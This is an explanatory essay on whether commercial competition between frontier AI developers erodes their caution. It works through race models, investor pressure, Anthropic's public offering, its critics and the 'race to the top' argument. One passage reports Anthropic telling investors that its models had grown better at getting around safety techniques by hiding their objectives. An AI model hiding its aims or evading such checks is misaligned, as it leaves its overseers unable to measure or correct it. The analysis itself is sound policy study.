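# Commercial race pressure and the caution of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

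## The prediction and what would count as evidence for it

Race pressure is the loss that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer expects in sales, funding, staff or influence if it moves more slowly than its rivals. Before 2023, a loose group of researchers and commentators, most of them worried about the long-run dangers of AI, expected this pressure to build. They reasoned that if AI improved step by step, it would earn large sums long before it transformed the economy. The money would attract rivals, and the competition would make developers less careful. There are now several years of evidence on this prediction, mostly about a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

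Hardly anyone stated the whole prediction. Different people made different parts of it, with varying confidence, and some who expected commercial money and rival developers drew a hopeful conclusion.

### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the passage from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. In a 2014 comparison of the possibilities for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Cotton-Barratt and Ord put the end point either at ability far beyond the human in almost all areas or at a world where AI does almost all economically productive work. A sudden takeoff takes months, weeks or days. A gradual takeoff takes years or decades, and AI passes through many useful and profitable stages. The older labels are "fast" and "slow", and some writers prefer "continuous" to "slow". The dispute over which to expect goes back at least to 2008,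 when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, in front of thousands of blog readers, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the industrial revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades.

"Slow" turned out to be a bad word for a gradual takeoff, which can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The article describes a model that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released in January 2023. Davidson's takeoff is gradual, but it takes only about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. A gradual takeoff differs from a sudden one mainly in that developers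 have products, customers and investors for years before it is complete, whereas they have little to sell before a sudden jump.

Planners cared whether takeoff would be sudden or gradual because the two call for different work. In a sudden takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did at the start, so the people already worried about it will do most of the research on making AI behave as intended. In a gradual takeoff, many of the same problems appear early, in ordinary products, and companies will work on them for their own reasons. The outcome then depends heavily on the habits of those companies, and planners have to guess what they will neglect. Buck Shlegeris's *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) describes this as a collaboration across time with later developers "who we fear won't be cautious enough in some ways".

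Some people thought a gradual path to AGI was safer, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) treats that as OpenAI's view.

### Where the prediction came from

The economic half of the prediction comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make, and that this AI would already be valuable enough to transform the world. He thought the real disagreement was about the period before powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to radically change the world during that period, while his opponents expected the world to look much like it did in 2018 until somebody gained a decisive advantage.

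Christiano also defined gradual takeoff numerically, as world output doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the usual rate of about 3%, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his "slow" case is far faster than normal growth. He later gave about a 30% chance that the one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it.

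Christiano's comments on safety were fairly hopeful. A gradual takeoff would leave time to try out approaches to safety and for policymakers to respond, but only a few years, which people could easily waste.

The more pessimistic half of the prediction appears in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (Addison, 2021), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. JP Addison had believed for years in a sudden takeoff with a single winner, but was now "at least half-persuaded" that it would be gradual and multipolar, with several comparably powerful developers. Addison wrote that a race to the bottom was a much bigger worry in such a world, and that keeping the leading laboratories concerned about safety would get harder as their economic reasons to ignore it grew.

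A commenter called Mauricio accepted the part about racing, since more companies have reason to enter if AI looks useful earlier, but questioned why a company would have an incentive to *ignore* safety. Mauricio argued that, at worst, customers and regulators would give companies very little reason to care about safety, which would also happen in a sudden takeoff. Persuading companies to care would then be equally hard in both cases.

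Addison answered with an example in which safe AI costs 10% more to build. A few laboratories that are not yet "ruthlessly optimized" might accept the extra cost, but a trillion-dollar company would need a lot of public pressure, because its bosses reached the top by caring about costs of that size. This argument rests on the size of companies and the sort of person who runs them, so it would apply even to a monopolist. Mauricio then tried to write it out in full, left a blank where the reason should go, and suggested two ways to fill it. Shareholders who can see how much money is at stake might hire chief executives who maximise profit ruthlessly, or fierce competition might let companies with such executives get ahead. Mauricio also listed ways the argument could fail: richer shareholders might value extra profit less, evidence of danger might make them more willing to pay for safety, and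 one developer might use the extra time to build a lead so large that competition weakened. Addison replied that it all seemed reasonable. The argument about profit-maximising chief executives therefore began as a sceptic's guess at what someone else might have meant.

The most useful idea in the thread may be a question from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asked how large the "alignment tax" would be, meaning the extra time, money and testing needed to do a task safely. If the tax is 1% of training time, perhaps every developer will accept it, since they all want systems they can control and none of them wants lawsuits. If it is a hundred times the computing power plus three years of tests, far fewer will. The harm done by a race could therefore range from none to a great deal, depending on the size of the tax.

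Other early statements differ in how much they assert:

- OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, worried that the late stage of work on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close first. This is a fear with a promise attached, and it gives no odds.
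- Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made the fullest argument. They held that competition *could* lead companies to spend too little on safety, and said outright that they were analysing pessimistic scenarios and offering no forecast. Their case needs at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they conceded that there might not be one.
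- Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is the most definite. In the race to the bottom that Critch describes, any company that tries to hold on to its safety standards falls behind, whichever company it is. But Critch also pointed to research on past races to the top, and thought that such processes could arise at any speed of takeoff.

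That last point is a problem for the prediction, and Askell and colleagues added to it. They thought the advantage of moving first would be especially strong if AI progress came in jumps, because a company that leapt years ahead could undermine its competitors before customers or courts had time to react. By their reasoning, a gradual takeoff might well produce a longer race than a sudden one, perhaps one that never ends, but not obviously a more reckless one. The claim that competition erodes care is separate from the claim that *gradual progress* makes the erosion worse, and the evidence since 2023 comes almost entirely from one pattern of progress.

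Cotton-Barratt and Ord had also reached the opposite conclusion from much the same premises. They expected a gradual takeoff to lead to commercial licensing and give competitors time to catch up, but they preferred it because they thought concern about safety would spread through society and might increase the work on safety hundreds of times over.

### Four links

The prediction is easier to check one step at a time, so each row of the table gives one step, with an observation that would support it and one that would count against it.

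| Link | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is continuous | Each new model improves on the last by about as much as the earlier trend suggested | One developer's model lands several years ahead of the trend |
| Continuous progress yields large revenue early | AI earns tens of billions of dollars a year while the world economy still grows at its usual rate | AI remains mainly a research expense until shortly before it transforms the economy |
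| Revenue draws in capital and rivals | Investment rises with sales, and several developers stay close to the frontier | Sales grow, but one developer pulls away and the others give up |
| Rivalry lowers caution | Developers cut tests, loosen promises or drop delays when a rival gets close, and ease off when their lead widens | Developers in a close race keep up or increase their care as their models become more dangerous |

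A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. Evidence for the economic links also does little to support the claim about caution. Cotton-Barratt and Ord could accept every row of the table except the last.

Continuity is hard to judge from economic statistics. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against using them, because products can take years to spread after a first demonstration, so humans might lose control of AI before growth rates change at all. He preferred to ask whether small failures come before large ones, AI systems differ from one another, the public is alarmed, many projects are close to the lead, and the world has become generally strange. Progress in AI abilities is a more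 direct guide than any of these. Even a smooth record, however, confirms continuity only up to the present. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can still hold that today's products will level off at about the importance of the internet, and that something built on different principles will bring the takeoff.

Pre-transformative revenue is the money AI earns before it changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. A billion dollars a year of it would be very weak evidence, because machine translation alone might have earned that much, and nobody on either side of the takeoff debate doubted that software could sell. Revenue is stronger evidence when it is large, comes from many kinds of work and rises as models get more capable.

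Investment can also grow before sales do. In Davidson's model, impressive demonstrations come first, and investors then put in large sums at a moment he called "wakeup", which he guessed would come around 2034. By June 2023 Alexander already thought that date far too late. If investors are betting on future revenue, a race can start without the sales that were supposed to cause it, and it can stop when investors lose confidence. The number of competitors matters less than how close they are. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described the common gradualist picture as one in which other projects are always only slightly behind the leader. Caution is harder to maintain in that situation. Askell and colleagues noted that a front-runner with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

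The link from rivalry to caution is the hardest to test, and theory cannot settle it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who thinks it has must show the effect in the particular setting, for instance in evaluation, safety margins or the timing of releases. If a company cuts its tests after a rival's launch, the timing suggests that competition was the cause, but the company might have cut them anyway.

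### What caution is, and how it can rise and fall at once

Caution here means what a developer gives up for the sake of safety. Outsiders can observe three parts of it: the time and resources the developer puts into testing, the strictness and stability of its commitments, and its willingness to delay. Askell and colleagues' definition of responsible development is similar, but it also includes willingness to abandon a project.

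The words "gives up" matter in that definition. Addison was unsure whether making AI safer might also make it more valuable. To some extent it does, because customers want a model that does what they ask. Spending on this kind of safety is welcome, but a company indifferent to danger would pay for much of it too. A measure is better evidence of caution if the developer gives up sales or time that a rival could gain.

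The parts can also change independently. A company might double its testing staff in the same year that it weakens its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Delay is especially easy to misread, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company held back a release because it lacked chips or because it lacked safeguards, and a company short of chips has a strong incentive to cite safeguards.

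Whether a developer is cautious enough depends on how dangerous its models are. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 hours testing a model that has 10 abilities capable of serious harm, or 100 hours for each. Its next model has 40 such abilities, and the developer spends 2,000 hours testing it, or 50 hours for each. Its absolute caution has doubled, but its caution relative to the danger has halved. In general, if caution grows by a factor *g* and danger by a factor *d*, relative caution changes by a factor of *g/d*, so it falls whenever danger grows faster than caution. The company's claim that its testing is the most thorough in its history and its critics' claim that it is falling behind can then both be true.

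Relative caution is the kind that matters for the outcome. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a decline in it, with model development outpacing safeguards and spending on safety. But hours of testing alone don't show whether relative caution has fallen, because testing tools can improve. If better tools let one hour of testing do the work of three, the 2,000 hours are worth 6,000 of the old kind, or 150 for each dangerous ability, and relative caution has risen by half.

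Neither figure shows the effect of competition. If the same developer would have spent 3,000 hours testing the second model without competitors, then competition reduced its testing by a third, even though its testing doubled that year. We can't observe how many hours it would have spent without competitors.

A model's danger is also hard for outsiders to measure, because much of what they know about its harmful abilities comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests get weaker, they will tend to find fewer such abilities, and the developer's caution will seem to match the danger better than it does.

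## The case that commercial competition erodes caution

Nobody can observe the same developer with and without rivals, but a mathematical model allows the comparison. Writers on AI races usually start with the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how much safety a team would give up to finish first. In the model, teams that all know the danger and would all rather avoid it can still end up with a high chance of disaster.

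### A race with one prize

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Giving up every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with giving up precautions. Differences in skill decide most races if µ is 10, while the least careful team nearly always wins if µ is close to 0.

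A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose total safety, because skimping on safety would gain it nothing.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Now suppose one of the *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

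- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = µ/(*en*)

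as long as µ is smaller than *en*. If µ is larger, every team chooses total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives *s* = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams start at total safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.536. Its rival has the same reason to cut. They stop at 0.5, where each expects 0.25, because a team that moved alone would expect only 0.238 at 0.4 and 0.243 at 0.6. Each team now has the same chance of winning as at the start, but half the expected payoff.

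The other two cases give the teams more information. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which for these two teams is half its capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. When the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety to *s* − Δ or lower, so its payoff is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the second team would gain by overtaking. With two teams the gap averages 1/3, and the risk is again 67%.

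The equations give these chances of disaster when one thing changes at a time:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a bigger role for skill both make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

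Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team without this information has to choose one level of safety for every situation, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, can respond by taking more risk. AI companies today can try one another's products within hours of release, so their situation is closer to the last column than to the first. In the last column, the leader's safety depends entirely on the size of its lead, so the model predicts that a developer will become less careful when a rival closes in and more careful when it pulls ahead.

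These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for real companies. The zeros in the table show that rivals can compete and still choose total safety if cutting corners adds little speed. The speed lost to precautions is a form of Steve Byrnes's "alignment tax". The claim that competition erodes caution depends on precautions slowing a developer enough to change its place in the race.

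### When the race pays along the way

In the model, teams receive a prize only at the end of the race. There are no customers, lawsuits or small accidents before then, so a careless team faces no consequences until the disaster. The teams also know exactly how much risk they run, and all have the same enmity towards one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggested relaxing some of these assumptions, for example by making capabilities uncertain or letting the teams adjust over time.

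In a gradual takeoff, customers can punish a bad product years before anything catastrophic happens, which gives developers a reason to be careful. But a lead also earns money every month that buys computing power for the next model, and this encourages developers to move faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second effect could matter. A firm has a new model ready that will bring in an extra $200 million a month. Testing it for one more month would lower the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points. Such an incident would cost the firm $20 billion, so the extra testing is worth $400 million to it. If the delay costs only a month of the extra sales, $200 million, the firm should test.

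But the rival keeps developing its own models, and the firm may still be behind when the next model is due. In this hypothetical example, each month of lag costs $200 million at each release, for this model and the next five.

| What happens to the one-month lag | Sales lost over six models |
|---|---|
| The firm catches up before the next release | $0.20 billion |
| The lag halves at each release | $0.39 billion |
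| The lag stays at one month | $1.20 billion |
| The lag grows by a fifth at each release | $1.99 billion |

In the last row, lost sales reduce the firm's computing power, which delays its next model further. By the sixth model, the firm is about two and a half months behind. Testing would then cost the firm $1.99 billion and save it an expected $0.4 billion. The month of testing may still be worthwhile for society, since it is worth $4 billion if the incident would do $200 billion of damage in total.

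If both firms instead test for a month, neither falls behind the other, so each loses at most the first $200 million and saves $400 million. Both would prefer this to neither testing, but each is afraid to be the only one that waits.

The argument depends on whether a lag grows or shrinks, and there are good reasons to think it might shrink. Askell and colleagues point out that a company in second place can build on the leader's research for free and learn from its mistakes. Large cash reserves also weaken the link between this month's sales and next year's computing power. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. A company with that much money can lose a month's extra sales and still buy its chips. But investors supplied most of the money because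 they expect the company to stay near the front, so a lag might still reduce the computing budget through the next round of funding.

Compounding also complicates the pessimists' case, because if every lag grew, one developer would soon be far ahead and, by the logic of the race model, could then be careful without losing its lead. Askell and her co-authors cite economic research finding that endless research races tend to leave one firm in the lead. For commercial pressure to keep eroding caution, a lag has to be damaging enough to frighten a company but not so lasting that the leader no longer needs to race. Investors could maintain those conditions by continuing to fund the developers that are behind.

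### Why one careful company cannot fix it

The two firms that would both like to test face a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that responsible AI development can be such a problem. They thought many companies wanted their systems to carry about as much risk as society would choose, but that competition could push those companies below the standard they preferred, even if no one in the industry was reckless.

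Plenty of competition is harmless or good. A price war is also a collective action problem for sellers, but customers gain from it. Competition that erodes safety is different because much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. All three are weaker for AI. Buyers can't tell how safe a complicated model is, and often the developer can't either. Regulators have the same difficulty, and companies can avoid them by moving to another country. Liability is limited to what a company can pay, so the company has less reason to worry about the worst accidents.

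Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster if neither the developer nor its insurers can pay for the damage.

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

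- developers trust one another;
- they share large gains if all of them cooperate;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that cheats gains little;
- they share large losses if nobody cooperates.

Race pressure raises both the loss from cooperating alone and the gain from cheating. In the invented example, a compounding lag raises the cost of cooperating alone from $0.2 billion to $1.99 billion. The fifth condition seems to hold if the developers' warnings about catastrophe are sincere, but shared losses alone are not enough to prevent a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams race even though a disaster would give every team a payoff of zero.

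Gradual progress should help in one respect, because companies that compete again with every release can reward cooperation and punish cheating, which they could not do in a single sprint. But Askell and colleagues argue that if progress is continuous but very fast, laws and lawsuits may lag behind it, and the race becomes more like a single encounter. A takeoff could then be gradual enough for companies to fund a race but too fast for them to learn to trust one another.

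*AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser safety commitments speed up development and faster development encourages further loosening. This applies the race model's decline in caution to written commitments. The mechanism is clear, but showing that it operates would require evidence that one company's loosening led to another's.

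### Investors, managers and fixed bills

Pressure from investors can make AI developers less cautious, as lost sales can. This became a more pressing concern when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who expects that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, its share price will react and private investors will then put pressure on it.

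Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power to act on their displeasure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI.

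The pressure may instead come from inside. NPR reports that each founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion and that the 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per employee, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $2 million on paper. The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Tallarita imagines founders and employees joining forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests.

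All this shows a motive, but people do not always act on their motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day the shares began trading that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. He also said that the sale put it in a stronger financial position to do so. A company with plenty of cash can better afford to wait, but the sale also meant that the people who would have to approve a delay would lose more money from it.

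The selection of ruthless managers, which Mauricio raised in the 2021 forum discussion, is slower. For now, founder control prevents outside shareholders from installing a ruthless chief executive at Anthropic. But selection can also happen without replacing managers, if a careful company shrinks while a less careful one grows. With only a handful of frontier developers and a few years of competition, this kind of selection has had little time to have much effect.

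Growth may change a company's character faster than selection does. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and it now employs more than 5,000 people. Five sources are too few to measure a culture, but they describe a plausible way for revenue to reduce caution even without ruthless leadership, since revenue pays for hiring and new employees may care less about the company's original purpose.

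The third channel is fixed spending commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate.

The company owes the same bill for capacity whether it releases a model this month or next, so the bill by itself doesn't change the cost of a month's delay. It matters when cash might run short. A company that can meet its payments only if sales keep growing fast cannot afford several slow quarters in a row, and a long delay for safety could cause them. How much this matters depends on when the payments fall due and whether the company can cancel or resell the capacity.

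### The careful company's reason to hurry

A company may also race because it worries about safety. If it believes its rivals are careless, it can conclude that the world is better off with it in front, and that it should give up some caution to stay there.

Anthropic's history fits this pattern. Several former employees told Nolan that its founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. In an essay quoted by NPR, Amodei has since written that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He calls Anthropic's approach "a middle way". Even if the founders are right about their rivals, acting on their reasoning adds another competitor to the race.

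The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can illustrate the effect of such a belief, although the paper does not work out this case. Suppose there are two teams with µ = 1, and one has no enmity, meaning that it wants only to avoid a disaster and doesn't mind who wins. If it thought its rival was just as careful, it would choose total safety. But if it thinks the rival's safety is fixed at 0.4, it would expect total safety to let it win only 8% of the time and leave the chance of disaster at about 55%. Its best choice is to lower its own safety to about 0.73, which lets it win more often and reduces the chance of disaster to about 53%.

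Distrust can therefore have the same effect as enmity. If the team is right about its rival, cutting corners lowers the risk by less than 3 percentage points, but if the rival in fact chose total safety, the same decision raises the risk from zero to about 20%. These figures come from invented settings, but the imbalance matters because a company that earns money from staying ahead also has a motive to think badly of its competitors. Askell and colleagues raised a related worry that treating companies as purely profit-seeking, as they did for the sake of analysis, could be self-fulfilling.

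Commercial survival and the mission can then favor the same choices. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does, but will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic feels race pressure, since a company has legal reasons to be accurate with investors. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic will behave, because lawyers try to include every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

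### Who holds the view in late 2026

Some leaders of the competing companies agree that the race is harmful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in November 2026 that the developers were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", called this a bad thing and said more caution was needed. Amodei wrote in September that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make the risks of AI more acute. Their agreement is some evidence of harm, since both see the pressure from inside, but both also gain if the public blames the race for what their companies do.

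The critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees with him about the race. But he argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of that concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf wants governments to set the rules, because he expects companies to revise their own whenever those rules get in the way.

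The most prominent attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It also says that Anthropic has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests and has weakened its safety pledges. The centre's announcement, as reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), specifies that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February.

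The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Some signatories run AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good.

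A coalition this broad is strong evidence about Anthropic's reputation, but it gives limited support to the claim that *competition* makes developers careless. Verdon presumably doesn't object to speed. The statement also puts much of the blame on ambition, and a company that wanted power would have reason to hurry even without a close rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was harsher, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. His remark shows how far opinion has moved in his circle but gives little indication of why.

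In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson answered the company's critics in general terms. The spokesperson said Anthropic has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by making safety something on which AI companies compete. If that has worked, Anthropic's presence near the front has made its rivals more careful, and the race model's assumption that every gain in safety is a loss of speed is wrong.

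## The case that competition is not eroding caution

People who doubt that commerce is making AI developers careless have different reasons. Anthropic's leaders think a company can use competition to make its rivals safer. OpenAI's leaders have argued that releasing AI in small steps teaches everyone to handle it carefully. Others accept that developers are racing, but attribute the race to rivalry between countries or the hope of lasting power.

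### Competing on safety

Anthropic's "race to the top" is easiest to understand from a decision that hurt its business. The company had about 50 employees when it finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Amodei delayed its release for more safety tests, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME magazine, the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

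Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma. He told Perrigo that the market rewarded companies for taking risks and punished responsible ones, and that he wanted to change the industry so that the dilemma disappeared. He therefore accepts much of the pessimists' account of the market in 2022 but disagrees about whether one company can change it.

A careful company that succeeds commercially could influence its rivals through customers, regulators and people choosing where to work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described the company's bet as "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

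The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can show how large the reward for safety would have to be, although they did not work out this case. Suppose that customers, recruits and regulators give back a fraction *r* of the points that a team loses by being careful. If no team knows any team's capability, the equilibrium becomes

*s* = µ/((1 − *r*)*en*)

with *s* still capped at 1. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 when *r* is a quarter, and is total when *r* is a half. Five teams choose total safety only if *r* is at least 0.8. The market doesn't have to repay the whole cost of precautions to make a race safe, but it has to repay more of it as rivals multiply.

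Customers seem to reward developers for some of their caution. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that clients of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Many business customers also felt that Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets or writing hate speech. Amodei argued that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers, since consumer companies often depend on advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive.

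By December 2025, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in a year. According to figures the two companies gave investors that summer, Anthropic's revenue from businesses that build their own products on its models was $3.1 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

These sales show that a company can have a reputation for safety and still grow fast, but they don't show that safety caused the growth. Kahn found that Claude won customers largely because it did useful work better than its rivals, especially writing code. The design company Figma, for example, chose it for a new product because its code was consistently impressive. When Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz linked the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with those of its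 rivals, which suggests that customers were paying mainly for ability.

Ability and everyday safety are hard to separate, though. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask.

Public failures also harm companies, which react to them quickly. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay that mostly argues against depending on competition, grants that customers get upset when a model proves untrustworthy. It quotes a chief executive promising on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive the same day, and adds that once one company finds a fix, its competitors face pressure to find one too.

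This does little about flaws that buyers can't see, and the catastrophes that most worry pessimists involve such flaws, such as an AI that hides its aims from its developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure how well they are aligned. If the developer struggles to measure a danger, its customers can hardly pay extra to avoid it. In the equation above, *r* might be close to 1 for invented facts and close to 0 for hidden aims.

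Publicity about danger may not help sales. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that putting safety first had reassured corporate buyers, but the magazine suggested that his constant warnings might be part of the problem.

#### The company that doesn't follow

A deeper objection, made in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, is that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every company acts safely. Anthropic often cites the safety framework it published in September 2023 as proof that good practice spreads. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, but Meta took 17 months to follow. A single careless developer near the frontier could cause a disaster even if all the others improve.

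It is also unclear how much of the similarity between companies' policies came from imitating Anthropic. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that all the companies faced pressure from regulators, which could have led them to write similar policies without Anthropic's example. Imitation can also reduce caution. When Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

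Defenders can answer that the race to the top was never meant to be enough on its own. Amodei told Perrigo that he hoped voluntary policies would put pressure on competitors and eventually inspire binding regulation, which would also cover companies that ignored the example. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim more modest. If competition on safety is not enough without a law, then until one passes, voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", as Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned. Anthropic (2026) has since reviewed what its own policy achieved.

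### Learning from early releases

OpenAI's case for optimism depends less on customers than on gradual release. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to see what the technology does and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. The company wanted to release weaker systems first and learn from them, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

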